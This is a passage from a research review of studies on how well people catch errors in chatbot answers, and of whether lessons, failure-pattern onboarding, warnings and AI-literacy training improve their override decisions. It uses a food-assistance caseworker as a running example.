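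The researchers published average ratings but no catch rates, so d′ can't be calculated, but the gap between the ratings of genuine and false answers serves much the same purpose. Without search results, people rated genuine answers 3.98 and subtle falsehoods 3.66, a gap of 0.32. The gap was 0.62 for people who saw ready-made results and 0.74 for people who searched. For blatant falsehoods, the gaps were 0.97, 1.34 and 1.53, in the same order. People who searched also rated genuine answers higher than the other groups did, at 4.16, whereas more suspicion would have lowered that rating.

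Even so, people who searched rated subtle falsehoods 3.42 on average, still on the accurate side of "unsure", although about nine in ten sets of search results contained a correct answer. Participants were least confident in their ratings of subtle falsehoods, so some may have sensed a problem they couldn't identify.

The experiment required the third group to search, so it measures how much checking helps but not how often people would check unprompted. The benefit probably also depends on the kind of error. Search results can reveal a wrong date, but they would not show the caseworker that 19 hours does not meet a 20-hour minimum.

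### Errors in the middle of a task

Asking people to rate an answer's accuracy also reminds them that it may be wrong, a reminder they don't get in ordinary work. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 77 people from two universities three kinds of task, with 15 minutes per attempt and a chatbot whose answers contained planted errors. In one task, participants ranked objects by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, and the chatbot gave a wrong ranking with bad reasons, such as that matches are crucial on the moon because oxygen is limited. In another, it summarized an article about sneezing with 11 facts altered. In the third, participants planned a trip to Copenhagen, and the chatbot supplied 20 false details, such as wrong admission prices. It kept to its errors when participants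 challenged it.

These tasks match the four kinds of error more closely than the rating experiments do. The argument about matches is a reasoning slip, and the altered facts in the summary are misattributions. Liu and colleagues intended the travel task to represent outdated information, although it also included made-up locations. They scored the survival task differently from the other two and reported no overall catch rates, so the results don't show which kind people caught most often.

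Participants ranked the survival objects less accurately with the chatbot than without it. In the travel task, people who let many errors through pasted text five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, unedited. People who let few through pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes revised the text. In the travel and summary tasks, some of the more careful participants read the instructions closely before using the chatbot.

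Nine of the heavily reliant participants paused, went back to the chatbot with a question such as "But there is no air on the moon?", and then accepted its reply. This matters for training because they had noticed the error and still didn't override it. The evidence is tentative, though, because the group is small and the pattern came from a search through 154 clusters of mouse and keyboard activity. The researchers had also told participants to use the chatbot and warned that their pay might otherwise suffer, which would have encouraged pasting its answers.

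Educated people can also miss plausible errors. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had three academics in communication technology judge answers from four chatbots over three rounds, and concluded that evaluators recognize fewer errors as answers become more fluent and plausible. The three tended to give credit for long answers with many references, even when the references were poor. In the last round, one question concerned a UNESCO charter on AI education that does not exist. Gemini correctly replied that there was no such charter but then listed changes anyway, and none of the three academics reported the contradiction.

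The conclusion about plausibility is a reasonable interpretation, but the study did not test it. The questions and the form changed each round, and nobody compared fluent and clumsy versions of the same error. Three evaluators are also too few to estimate a rate for the general public.

### Losing the option of "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, measures the effect of wrong advice in five experiments with film questions and a total of 3,132 participants. In the first, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In a repeat with pre-recorded advice, the rates were 44% and 3%. In the last experiment, the advice appeared without being requested, as it does above many search results, and the rates were 35% and 1%.

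Paying participants for accuracy helped only a little. In three of the experiments, some participants earned ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Paid participants with AI declined at most 8% of the time, in an experiment where paid participants without it declined 41% of the time. Payment made people with AI more accurate, for instance raising their share of correct answers from 7% to 14% in the last experiment. Paid participants also consulted the AI less often when it was optional.

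The effect on accuracy is the most worrying result for oversight. Unpaid participants with AI answered more questions than those without it but got only 9.2% right, compared with 27.5%. The advice must have replaced some correct answers as well as filling blanks. In the one experiment that measured confidence, unpaid participants with AI rated their confidence at 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for those without it.

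It is untested whether people stop saying "I don't know" as readily with a chatbot that is mostly right. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest teaching people how and when models fail as a possible remedy, but none of the five experiments tested such training.

### Noticing, locating and classifying

The experiments so far concern noticing that something is wrong. Locating the faulty passage and classifying the error are separate abilities. The caseworker might feel that her chatbot's reply about the student is wrong (noticing), point to "so he meets the rule" (locating), and recognize a reasoning error (classifying). She could also notice the problem without locating or classifying it.

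Evidence on the last two comes mainly from researchers who pay people to label errors in model output and report how much the labellers agree. Agreement doesn't prove that a label is correct, since two people can make the same mistake. But if trained labellers disagree about what to call an error, we can't expect a course's trainees to agree much more. The usual measure is kappa (κ), which corrects for chance agreement. It is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by guessing and 1 when they always agree.

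The fullest account is *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021), in which crowd workers compared machine-written news summaries with the original articles. The workers were not linguists, but they did a tutorial with feedback and had to score 85% on a test before starting. Three workers judged whether each of 4,942 sentences was factual and, if it wasn't, chose from a list of error types such as a wrong name, a wrong time or place, or information from outside the article. Their agreement (κ) was 0.58 on whether a sentence was factual and 0.39 on the type of error, even though the second figure covers only sentences that all three had judged to be wrong.

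Later work on chatbot answers found a similar drop in agreement. *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (2024) introduced six error types, which *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) lists as entity, relation, invented, contradictory, unverifiable and subjective. The 2024 paper's annotators reached 75.1% agreement on whether a sentence contained an error and 60.3% on the exact type. In *HalluScope* (2026), which covers models that handle images as well as text, three people reviewed 100 labelled examples with 12 possible types. They usually agreed that a passage was wrong but sometimes disagreed on the type.

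People agree much more on the type of error when they can see the correct version. For *HalluVerse25* (2025), pairs of native speakers trained for 45 minutes and then saw each altered sentence beside the original. Their κ for error type ranged from 0.72 in Arabic to 0.81 in Turkish. A follow-up with a similar design, *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), reports an average of 0.83. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators who had verified answers reached at least 0.94, though they had the easier task of distinguishing false claims stated as fact from wrong answers that admitted uncertainty.

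The schemes differ, so these figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of the difficulty in naming an error comes from not knowing the truth. So until the caseworker has checked the reply against the correct paragraph, her label is a guess about where to look. Only then can she name the error with some confidence.

Locating errors is hard too. In *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), a team competing in an error-detection contest labelled the English practice material by hand and compared its labels with the official ones. The overlap averaged 0.43, where 1 means that both marked exactly the same text. The best human labeller reached 0.48 and the team's best software 0.57. The team suspected that its members had lacked the reference texts behind the official labels and had followed different guidelines. *Enoki* (2026) points out that annotators often mark a whole phrase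 when only a word or two in it is wrong. Some of the disagreement is therefore harmless, since an overseer who marks the right phrase has still found the error.

Better instructions don't always get annotators to agree on whether an error is present, let alone what kind it is. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) ran a trial round with 17 annotators, rewrote its guidelines after studying their mistakes, and then had three annotators label everything afresh. Agreement among the three on whether a response contained any unsupported passage was still only κ = 0.39 to 0.55, depending on the task.

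In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a widely used scheme for evaluating translations, specialists mark each error and give it a category and a severity. A later method, Error Span Annotation, keeps the marking and the severity but drops the categories. This makes the work quicker and lets people with less training do it, but the annotations no longer show whether a system tends to mistranslate words or leave them out.

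### Which errors people confuse

No study described here measures how often people confuse the four kinds of error with one another. The schemes for classifying errors in summaries and chatbot answers have no category for outdated knowledge. Pagnoni and colleagues' nearest equivalent to reasoning slips is faulty links between statements, and they found too few of these to say much about them.

The records of disagreement are still useful, because some confusions are worse for an overseer than others. When two workers saw a pronoun that referred to nobody in the summary, the third often marked no error, and this accounted for 69.7% of the dissenting labels. An overseer who did the same would miss the error. People had just read the article and filled in the missing name without noticing, even though the instructions described this mistake.

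Workers also confused statements that contradicted the article with statements that the article didn't contain. That confusion would matter less to the caseworker, because she checks for both errors by reading the same paragraph of the manual and can't accept the chatbot's citation in either case.

People without a shared scheme use the names of errors loosely. In the warning experiment, 58% of participants afterwards chose "logical errors" as a reason for judging answers false, although the researchers had asked the model to alter details and add inventions, not to reason badly. Many may have meant only that a claim was absurd. The three academics in Oliveira and colleagues' study confused correctness with being up to date. They gave the same score to an answer about AI in Portuguese schools but explained it differently. One said the information was out of date, another that the answer was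 incomplete, and the third that it was off topic.

Teaching people categories of error might help them notice errors even if they never learn to apply the labels consistently. Pagnoni and colleagues' crowd workers judged whether sentences were factual, and their majority verdict matched an expert's with a κ of 0.86, compared with 0.65 in earlier work with three crowd workers per item. Pagnoni and colleagues credit their well-defined categories, which gave workers specific things to look for. Martin-Boyle and colleagues' checklist helped scientists in a similar way. But Pagnoni and colleagues also gave workers a tutorial, an entrance test and bonuses for accuracy, and removed those who did badly on planted errors. Any of these could explain the higher agreement.

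A wrong label does harm when it leads the overseer to a check that won't catch the error. If the caseworker mistakes the slip about working hours for outdated information, she will look up the current rule, find that it does say 20 hours, and perhaps approve the application.

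## Teaching overseers where a particular model tends to fail

An overseer usually has to check an answer before she can confidently say what kind of error it contains, but she can know before reading it that the model often gets such questions wrong. If the food-assistance office has noticed that its chatbot often makes mistakes about students who have two jobs, a supervisor can tell the caseworker on her first day. A failure pattern is a description of a group of tasks on which a given model is often wrong. Researchers often call training in these patterns "onboarding". Learning the patterns should be easier than learning the four kinds of error, because the trainee only has to recognize what a question is about.

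### From checked answers to a rule

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) divide the method into four stages in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*. They say Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) were the first to carry out all four, in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*.

1. Collect: give the model many questions with known answers, and separate its right answers from its wrong ones.
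2. Find patterns: look for what the wrong answers have in common, usually with software, and describe each pattern in a phrase such as "linear equations in one variable".
3. Teach: turn each phrase into guidance ("do not use the model for linear equations in one variable") and let people practise on sample questions.
4. Test: measure whether the guidance helps.

Researchers can take their questions from published exams, which come with answer keys. The food-assistance office has no answer key, so someone who knows the rules would first have to check hundreds of the chatbot's replies.

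A pattern is worth teaching if it accounts for a good share of the model's errors and the model is often wrong within it. Stringham and colleagues measure the two properties separately:

coverage = wrong answers in the pattern ÷ all of the model's wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers in the pattern ÷ right answers in the pattern

Suppose the office has checked 1,000 of the chatbot's answers and found 100 errors, and that two patterns look promising.

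| Pattern | Answers | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: students with two jobs | 60 | 30 | 30 | 30% | 1.0 |
| B: anything about income | 200 | 20 | 180 | 20% | 0.11 |

The chatbot is wrong on 10% of the answers in pattern B, the same rate as for all its answers. So although B covers a fifth of the errors, a caseworker who knows that a question is about income can't infer that the answer is more or less likely to be wrong. A pattern's ratio of wrong to right answers has to be compared with the model's overall ratio, which here is 100 ÷ 900, or 0.11.

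If the caseworker rejects every answer in a pattern and accepts all the others, the pattern's coverage is her catch rate. With pattern A, she catches 30% of the errors and wrongly rejects 30 of the 900 right answers (3.3%), for a d′ of about 1.3. With pattern B, she catches 20% of the errors but also rejects 20% of the right answers, so her d′ is zero.

Rejecting everything in a pattern is still a crude policy, since half the answers in A are right. Stringham and colleagues treat an error ratio of 0.5 as high enough to teach, which means the model is wrong one time in three. An overseer who rejected every answer in such a pattern would throw out two right answers for each error she caught.

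A better use of the pattern is to demand less evidence before overriding answers that fit it. The best threshold, β*, is proportional to the ratio of right to wrong answers (the inverse of the error ratio). The ratio of right to wrong answers is 9 for the chatbot as a whole, 1 within pattern A and about 12 outside it. If the costs of mistakes stay the same, the caseworker should override an answer about a student with two jobs on evidence one ninth as strong as she would need without knowing the pattern, and should require slightly stronger evidence to override other answers.

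The error ratio that justifies a warning depends on the stakes. Stringham and colleagues suggest that a ratio of 0.33, or one wrong answer in four, could be enough in medical diagnosis, and that very accurate models may need low cutoffs because they have no patterns with high error ratios. They also warn that a pattern with high coverage can be too vague. For example, "complex problem solving" may include most of a model's errors but also many of its right answers.

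### Finding the patterns

Nobody can teach overseers where a model fails if its errors are scattered over many small topics. Stringham and colleagues looked for larger patterns in a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems that its makers had sorted by 49 curriculum standards. For GPT-3.5-turbo, five standards had an error ratio of at least 0.5, and together they accounted for 37.6% of its errors. For the more capable GPT-4o, only one standard reached that ratio, and it accounted for 11.2% of the model's errors. The researchers excluded one standard with 0% accuracy as an outlier, though trainees would have found that pattern the most useful.

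An overseer who learned GPT-4o's one pattern and applied it perfectly would thus catch about a ninth of the model's errors that way. Both models are old, and two models are too few to establish a trend. But if better models make fewer and more scattered errors, this kind of training will help their overseers less. Nobody designed the curriculum to match a model's weaknesses, so grouping the problems differently might reveal larger patterns.

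Most real questions come without such labels, so software has to find the groups. In IntegrAI, a method Mozannar and colleagues developed in 2023, volunteers do the task alone and then with the AI, and the researchers record when they rely on it. A program then converts each question or image into a list of numbers, so that similar items have similar numbers.

Next, the program looks for a region of the map, defined by a centre and a radius, in which people would make fewer mistakes if they always relied on the AI or always ignored it. It scores each region by how many fewer mistakes people would make than they do now. The region must be neither too small nor too large, and the same choice must be best for most of the items in it. The program keeps the best region and then searches for another that would reduce mistakes further.

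Finally, a language model writes a summary of the region from 15 examples inside it and 5 outside. The program then finds the outside example that fits the summary best and the inside example that fits it worst, and the language model revises the summary to account for them. In one case, the first summary described highways at night in clear, rainy or snowy weather. After the program found a busy city street outside the region that resembled this description, the language model added that the highways were uncongested.

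Because the score compares each choice with people's habits, the method can skip a weakness that people already allow for. It can also produce a rule to trust the AI more, so the lessons cover a model's strengths as well as its failures.

Stringham and colleagues tested whether this method and three others could rediscover patterns they already knew from the labels. A language model rated each description from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match), and its ratings agreed closely with a human judge's. Descriptions that scored 4 were usually good enough to teach, while those scoring 3 often left out something important. IntegrAI's average never exceeded 3.25. A much simpler method, giving GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common, averaged 4.47 on one set of exam questions but only 2.86 on one model's errors in school mathematics.

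A poor description can lead a trainee to doubt the wrong problems. For example, one known pattern was multiplying and dividing fractions, but one generated description was of complex fraction arithmetic, "especially addition and subtraction". The ratings are also a weak measure of false patterns, because only the best match for each known pattern counted towards the average.

### What people did with the lessons

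Letting people work out the patterns themselves is one way to avoid bad descriptions. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, tried this with questions about Wikipedia passages. They simulated an AI that was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others. Trainees answered nine questions that an algorithm had chosen to represent the AI's strengths and weaknesses. After each question, they saw the right answer and the AI's answer, compared two related examples, and wrote a rule about when to trust the AI.

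The trainees then faced 15 new questions, which they could answer themselves or hand over to the AI without seeing its answer. Their answers scored 58.2 out of 100 for overlap with the right words, against 57.6 for an untrained group. Each group had 50 people. The comparison put the trainees at a disadvantage, because the untrained people could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. Trainees scored higher than the untrained group on the questions they chose to answer themselves (67.6 against 57.6) but lower on those they handed over (50.7 against 57.8).

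Only half of the trainees wrote rules that matched the AI's actual strengths and weaknesses, even though its failures were as clear-cut as they could be. Others wrote rules that were too broad, such as saying the AI was good at "people" when it was good at musicians, or rules that had nothing to do with the topics. The 25 who got the rules right scored 62.8, and the other 25 scored 53.5. Careful people may have both written better rules and given better answers, so the difference doesn't prove that the rules helped.

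This result led Mozannar and colleagues to have software write the rules in their 2023 experiments. In one task, participants looked for traffic lights in blurred photos of roads, with help from an image-recognition model. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5-turbo, which gave an answer and a one-sentence explanation. Those who received lessons tried an example for each region, learned whether they and the AI had been right, then read the rule and looked at more examples. Some participants also saw on-screen recommendations about whether to use the AI's answer.

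| Share of correct answers | Blurred photographs | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI, recommendations only | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| People with AI, lessons and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |

The lessons raised accuracy on the photographs by a statistically significant 5.4 points (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple comparisons) but made no difference on the exam questions. People who received recommendations without lessons scored lower on the exam questions, but after the same correction the drop could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

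The rules themselves seem unlikely to have produced the gain on the photographs. One of them covered "city streets and highways with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage", which fits nearly every photograph of a road. The lessons also included practice with feedback, which may explain much of the gain. Another group, which practised with feedback on examples chosen by a different method but saw no written rules, reached 80.4%. This is not significantly better than having no lessons, but the gap between the two trained groups is also small enough to be due to chance.

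On the exam questions the rules were much clearer, for example "Questions related to psychology and neuroscience", yet the lessons added nothing. One likely reason is that the comparison group already knew the patterns. Every participant first read a card listing the model's accuracy by subject, including 86% in psychology and sociology, 43% in machine learning and 42% in global facts, so the experiment measured what the lessons added to that card. An office could easily make such a card, and none of these results shows that a longer course on failure patterns would work better.

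Mozannar and colleagues suggest two other reasons. GPT-3.5-turbo's explanations sometimes stated that the model lacked the information to answer, so participants already had a useful warning. The model was also far more accurate than the participants, so even those who rightly distrusted its answer would often have had no better one to give.

### Predicting where the model will fail

The accuracy of a person and a model together depends partly on what the person knows about the subject, so Stringham and colleagues repeated the exam task with a different measure. They asked 20 people to say, for each of 20 exam questions, whether they would use the AI, would not use it, or were uncertain. The participants then learned the rules from the 2023 experiment and judged the same questions again.

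Eighteen of the 20 participants scored higher the second time. The average gain was large (Cohen's d = 0.88) and statistically significant (p = 0.0009). Participants without graduate training in computer science gained 20 percentage points, compared with 11 for the others, which is encouraging for training non-experts.

The results by subject are more mixed. The table shows the largest changes and a few typical ones.

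| Subject of the question | Correct predictions before lessons | After lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Sociology | 33% | 67% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Questions that matched no rule | 0% | 63% |
| High-school computer science | 33% | 33% |
| Anatomy | 50% | 40% |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

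Predictions improved mainly on subjects that the rules mentioned by name. They got worse on four subjects that the rules didn't mention, and Stringham and colleagues suggest that participants applied a rule too broadly. One rule described the model as reliable on sociology, and participants seem to have applied it to moral scenarios too. They expected the model to fail on 16 of the moral scenarios questions before the lessons and on only 3 afterwards. Moral scenarios was one of the model's weakest subjects, with an accuracy of 44% according to the card from the 2023 experiment.

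Participants also applied a warning too broadly. The rules described the model as likely to fail at questions with calculations. After the lessons, fewer participants expected it to succeed in statistics and machine learning, and their predictions in those subjects got worse. A warning about students with two jobs might likewise make the caseworker doubt correct answers about any student, and reassurance about pensioners might lead her to trust wrong answers about disabled people who also receive a pension.

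The overall gain is hard to interpret because of how the test treated questions that matched no rule. These seem to have made up 5 of each participant's 20 questions, and the right response to them was apparently "uncertain", which participants could not have known before the lessons. A rise from 0% to 63% on a quarter of the questions would alone add about 16 points to the average score, roughly the total gain. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to use the "uncertain" option. The study's description of the test screen also suggests that answers counted as correct when they agreed with the guidance. If so, the score measures how well people remembered and applied the rules, not how well they predicted the model's failures.

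The design has other weaknesses. Participants saw the same questions twice, and no control group did so without a lesson, so some of the gain may come from reconsidering the questions. Stringham and colleagues first tried to recruit online workers, but only two of the six people in their pilot seemed to have understood the task. They then recruited doctoral students in language technology and their friends, who were probably more motivated than most trainees and may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Participants took the second test straight after the lesson. The rules described GPT-3.5-turbo, which is much weaker than today's models. Even so, at least one participant was right on only 25% of the questions after the lessons.

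### Warnings beside the answer

Trainees who have to remember a rule may forget it or apply it to the wrong question. Showing the rule as a warning beside each answer it applies to avoids both problems. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested such warnings with 225 people across three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds.

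Each participant judged 30 items, and about a third of the participants worked without AI. The rest received answers from a mock AI that the researchers described as 90% accurate. It was right on 95% of the 20 ordinary items, but on only 40% of one group of five difficult items and 20% of another. Difficult items included very short reviews and two similar species of woodpecker. Half of the participants with AI also saw a warning beside each difficult item, for example that the model was 20% accurate on that type of item or often confused the two species.

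People with AI and warnings were more accurate overall than people without AI on the reviews (95% confidence interval 6 to 22 points) and on the birds (0 to 16 points). There was no difference on the satellite images, where people were about 90% accurate alone. But the relevant comparison for judging the warnings is with people who had the AI without them, and people with warnings were not significantly more accurate overall than that group on any of the three tasks.

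The warnings clearly helped people override the AI in only one group of items, the woodpeckers. Without a warning, people who saw the AI's answers did worse on woodpeckers than people without AI, and the warning removed that disadvantage. So people could tell the woodpeckers apart on their own, and the warning stopped them from abandoning their correct answers for the AI's.

On hotel reviews where the AI's answer was marked as 20% accurate, participants did no better with the warning than without it. Each review was either genuine or fake, so they could have been right 80% of the time by reversing every such answer, without knowing anything about hotels. Cabrera and colleagues think people didn't know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. An explicit instruction, such as "choose the opposite unless you have a good reason not to", might have helped more than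 a percentage.

Warnings about some items can also affect how people treat the rest. Cabrera and colleagues concluded that participants relied more on the AI for items without a warning, which helped in this experiment because the AI was right on 95% of them. If an office's list of error patterns is incomplete, the same habit would lead people to accept errors that nobody has found. The warnings did not significantly change how much participants said they trusted the AI, so a survey of trust would have missed these effects.

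### Teaching people what the model has learned

A course can teach people the clues a model uses, so that they get better at the task themselves, instead of teaching them when to distrust the model. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) did this with the same hotel reviews in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*. Models can spot the fake reviews from their wording better than people can. For instance, fake reviews mention "Chicago" more often, perhaps because people who have never stayed at a hotel tend to name the city instead of specific places in it.

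Lai and colleagues ran three experiments with 480 people each. In the first, participants took one of five short tutorials or none, and then judged without help whether 20 reviews were genuine. Some tutorials explained in writing what to look for, such as more concrete details about space in genuine reviews, and others showed ten examples with the telling words highlighted. Accuracy after the tutorials was about 60%, compared with 86% for the model. All five trained groups did better than the untrained one, but the difference was statistically significant for only two.

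In the second experiment, everyone took a tutorial, and some also saw coloured highlights in the reviews they were judging. Green marked words typical of genuine reviews, and red marked words typical of fake ones. The highlights raised accuracy to about 70%. In the third experiment, everyone had highlights, and trained people did better than untrained people. The short tutorial helped a little, but the highlights people saw as they worked helped more. In a separate study with 16 students, those who had learned the guidelines complained that there were too many to remember.

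Trainees were poor judges of how well the tutorials worked. Ninety per cent of those who took the tutorial combining guidelines with examples called it useful, the highest share for any tutorial, but it was not one of the two that significantly improved accuracy in the first experiment.

All ten examples in the tutorials happened to be ones the model had got right, so participants learned nothing about where it goes wrong. An overseer who relies on the model's clues will also tend to repeat its mistakes. Lai and colleagues give the example of a review of a New York hotel, in which "Chicago" may be an ordinary comparison. A trainee who had learned only that the word is suspicious would agree with the model's error.

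### Which questions, and what kind of error

The studies by Mozannar, Stringham and Cabrera and their colleagues taught or told people which tasks a model tends to fail at, and Lai and colleagues taught people the task itself. None taught people to recognize what kind of error an answer contains. Their results therefore provide evidence on whether training improves override decisions, but almost no evidence on whether people can learn to tell the four kinds of error apart.

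The two kinds of knowledge help at different steps. Knowing a failure pattern lets the caseworker suspect an answer about a student with two jobs before she reads it, but doesn't tell her whether to look up the paragraph, find the current income limit or add up the hours. Some answers that fit the pattern are right, so she still needs a check to tell them from the wrong ones. Knowing the four checks helps her on any topic, even one nobody has studied, but she still has to decide which of the day's answers to check.

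Failure patterns are also specific to one model. Cabrera and colleagues point out that an update can make users' expectations wrong, so the office would have to check a new batch of answers whenever it changed its chatbot. Lessons about AI in general should stay true for longer. Chiang and Yin examined such lessons in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (2022), and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) cites their work as evidence that AI literacy shapes trust and reliance.

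With little extra work, the people who check the chatbot's 1,000 answers could also record what kind of error each wrong answer contains. If they found that 25 of the 30 errors about students with two jobs were reasoning slips, the guidance could be "for students with two jobs, add up the hours yourself". The caseworker would then know when to doubt the chatbot and how to check its answer. A trial of such guidance would need a comparison group that received only the list of weak topics, to show whether naming the kind of error adds any benefit.

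## Lessons on why language models go wrong, and what people did afterwards

When an office changes its chatbot, a list of the old one's weak topics goes out of date, but the reasons language models make mistakes stay much the same. A caseworker who understood those reasons could doubt an income limit or a paragraph number from any chatbot, though she would still have to look it up. Several teams have tested whether people behave differently after learning these reasons, with participants ranging from middle-school pupils to physicians.

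### One lesson, two kinds of error

The closest test of teaching kinds of error separately was a 2.5-hour lesson that Li, Liu and colleagues gave in a summer course for high-school students in June 2025. *I would have completely trusted the LLM's response* reports on the 19 students who agreed to take part. The researchers explained how the knowledge cutoff leads to outdated answers and how writing word by word leads to invented citations. They also covered models' tendency to agree with users, and two remedies: using a model that searches the web, and comparing its answers with other sources.

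The students did two tasks before the lesson and two similar ones after it. In one, they answered questions about current events, such as whether Beyoncé had come to Chicago on her latest tour. The training data for the chatbots in the course software ended too early to include the answers. In the other, they had to find ten links supporting one side of a debate, a request that often leads a model to invent sources. They could use any tool, including the course's chatbots and a search engine. The software logged what they typed and pasted and when they left the page, and the students also described how they had worked.

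| Out of 19 students | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Described the knowledge cutoff when asked why models err | 1 | 16 |
| Accepted unverified answers about current events | 9 | 1 |
| Described how a model comes to invent content such as citations | 3 | 18 |
| Submitted at least one non-existent source | 7 | 4 |

The students learned both explanations about equally well, but their behaviour changed much more in one task than in the other. A fall from nine to one would rarely happen by chance, even in a group of 19. The fall from seven to four in the number of students submitting non-existent sources is much weaker evidence, because four students stopped and one started, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance more than a third of the time. Three of the four who still submitted non-existent sources had checked their answers about current events, so they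 were willing to check some things.

Knowledge and behaviour had little to do with each other even before the lesson. Of the 18 students who didn't mention the cutoff, 11 went beyond the chatbot for current events anyway, and the one student who did mention it relied on the chatbot. (By this count eight students had accepted unverified answers; Li and colleagues give both eight and nine.)

The study tested how students checked answers but didn't ask them to say what kind of error an answer contained. The lesson also didn't cover misattribution. The closest thing the researchers recorded was links to real pages unrelated to the debate, which were as common after the lesson as before.

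### Why the students checked facts more than links

Li and colleagues suggest that the difference came from how much effort checking took. Pasting a question about Beyoncé into a search engine takes no more effort than pasting it into a chatbot. Searching for debate articles takes good keywords and some patience, and students who used a model for this often said that using the model was faster. One student who debated regularly found the search easy and never used a model, which fits the explanation.

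A student can keep using the model and still check its links, each of which takes one click to open. One student asked a chatbot for titles and pasted each into Google to check that it existed, and found this faster than searching from scratch. Here the length of the task may matter more than the effort of each check, since there were ten links to open and at most four questions to look up, and some students may have grown tired or bored.

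Feedback is another possible reason. The class went over the answers to the first set of current-events questions, so students who had trusted the chatbot found out that it was wrong, but nobody told them which of their links were dead. Four students said they had switched to a search engine because of their earlier mistakes, and one wrote, "Last time, LLM lied to me". These comments are the most direct evidence for any of the explanations, although people are not always right about their own reasons.

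The current-events task was easier to check, shorter and followed by feedback, so the study can't show which of these differences mattered. Giving feedback on the dead links after the first round, and none on the current-events answers, would help separate the effect of feedback from the effects of the other two.

The scoring also made the current-events task easier to pass. Students passed it if they used another tool at any point, and a chatbot with web search counted. To pass the other task, they needed all ten links to work. The caseworker usually can't switch to a better chatbot, so the links task is the more realistic test for her.

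The chatbot's wording also made a difference. In the first round of current-events questions, students who had not yet had the lesson checked only 3 of 16 answers that the chatbot stated plainly, but 6 of 10 that mentioned a limit to its knowledge or advised checking. A timely reminder may therefore have some of the same effect as the lesson, at least when the answer mentions the model's limits.

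The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may come from doing a similar task twice. The second round came straight after the lesson, when the students could easily have guessed what their teachers hoped to see. There was no later test. The students had also chosen to take a summer course on AI, and most used chatbots often.

### A workshop to practise in and a text to read

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) included both an untrained comparison group and a short delay. Of the 116 participants, pupils at a French middle school mostly aged 13 to 15, 76 attended a two-hour workshop and 40 did not. Those who attended learned how models produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong, and discussed faults in sample answers. Then, in small groups, they received a goal and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would work, tried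 it, judged the answer, and revised the prompt if necessary.

Two days later, all the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out information the chatbot needed. The pupils didn't know this. Those who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7% in the other group. When they did accept one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% in the other group.

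The pupils also judged whether the chatbot's answers were correct. Both groups judged better when the prompt had been good, but the quality of the prompt made more difference to the workshop group's judgements. Clerc and colleagues interpret this as better judgement by the workshop group. The result is suggestive, but they analysed only the answers to prompts that pupils had accepted. The workshop group had rejected more of the poor prompts, so the two groups were judging different sets of answers.

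It is also unclear whether the pupils got better at telling good prompts from poor ones. The workshop group also accepted slightly fewer good prompts (74.4% against 79.2%). Its d′ for prompts was higher, at 0.53 against 0.28, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.15). Clerc and colleagues think that the workshop mainly helped pupils do something useful about a problem they had noticed. In support of this, when untrained pupils replaced a good prompt with their own, their answers scored about four points lower on a 20-point scale than when they kept it. Workshop pupils' scores did not drop in this way, so they seem to have learned how to write a replacement.

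Their final answers were only slightly better, scoring 11.4 points out of 20 against 10.3. Classes were assigned to the workshop by the school's timetable rather than at random, and 27 pupils who attended it missed the test. If the absent pupils were weaker or less interested, the workshop would look more effective than it was. A poor prompt is also a fault in the question rather than in the reply. The caseworker would make the same mistake if she asked whether a student qualifies without giving his working hours, but knowing how to avoid it would not help her spot a wrong income limit in the reply.

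A short text had a less welcome effect. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school to read one of two texts. One was a brief introduction to ChatGPT. The other, which took about four minutes to read, also covered how ChatGPT works, its typical failures, with screenshots, and advice on using it. The pupils then saw eight mathematical puzzles with ChatGPT's solutions, and four of the solutions were wrong. The puzzles supplied all the necessary facts, so the mistakes were mostly reasoning slips, such as subtracting five minutes instead of adding them.

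| | Brief introduction | Text on how and why ChatGPT fails |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 44.1% | 51.3% |
| False-alarm rate | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| d′, from the average rates | 0.73 | 0.37 |
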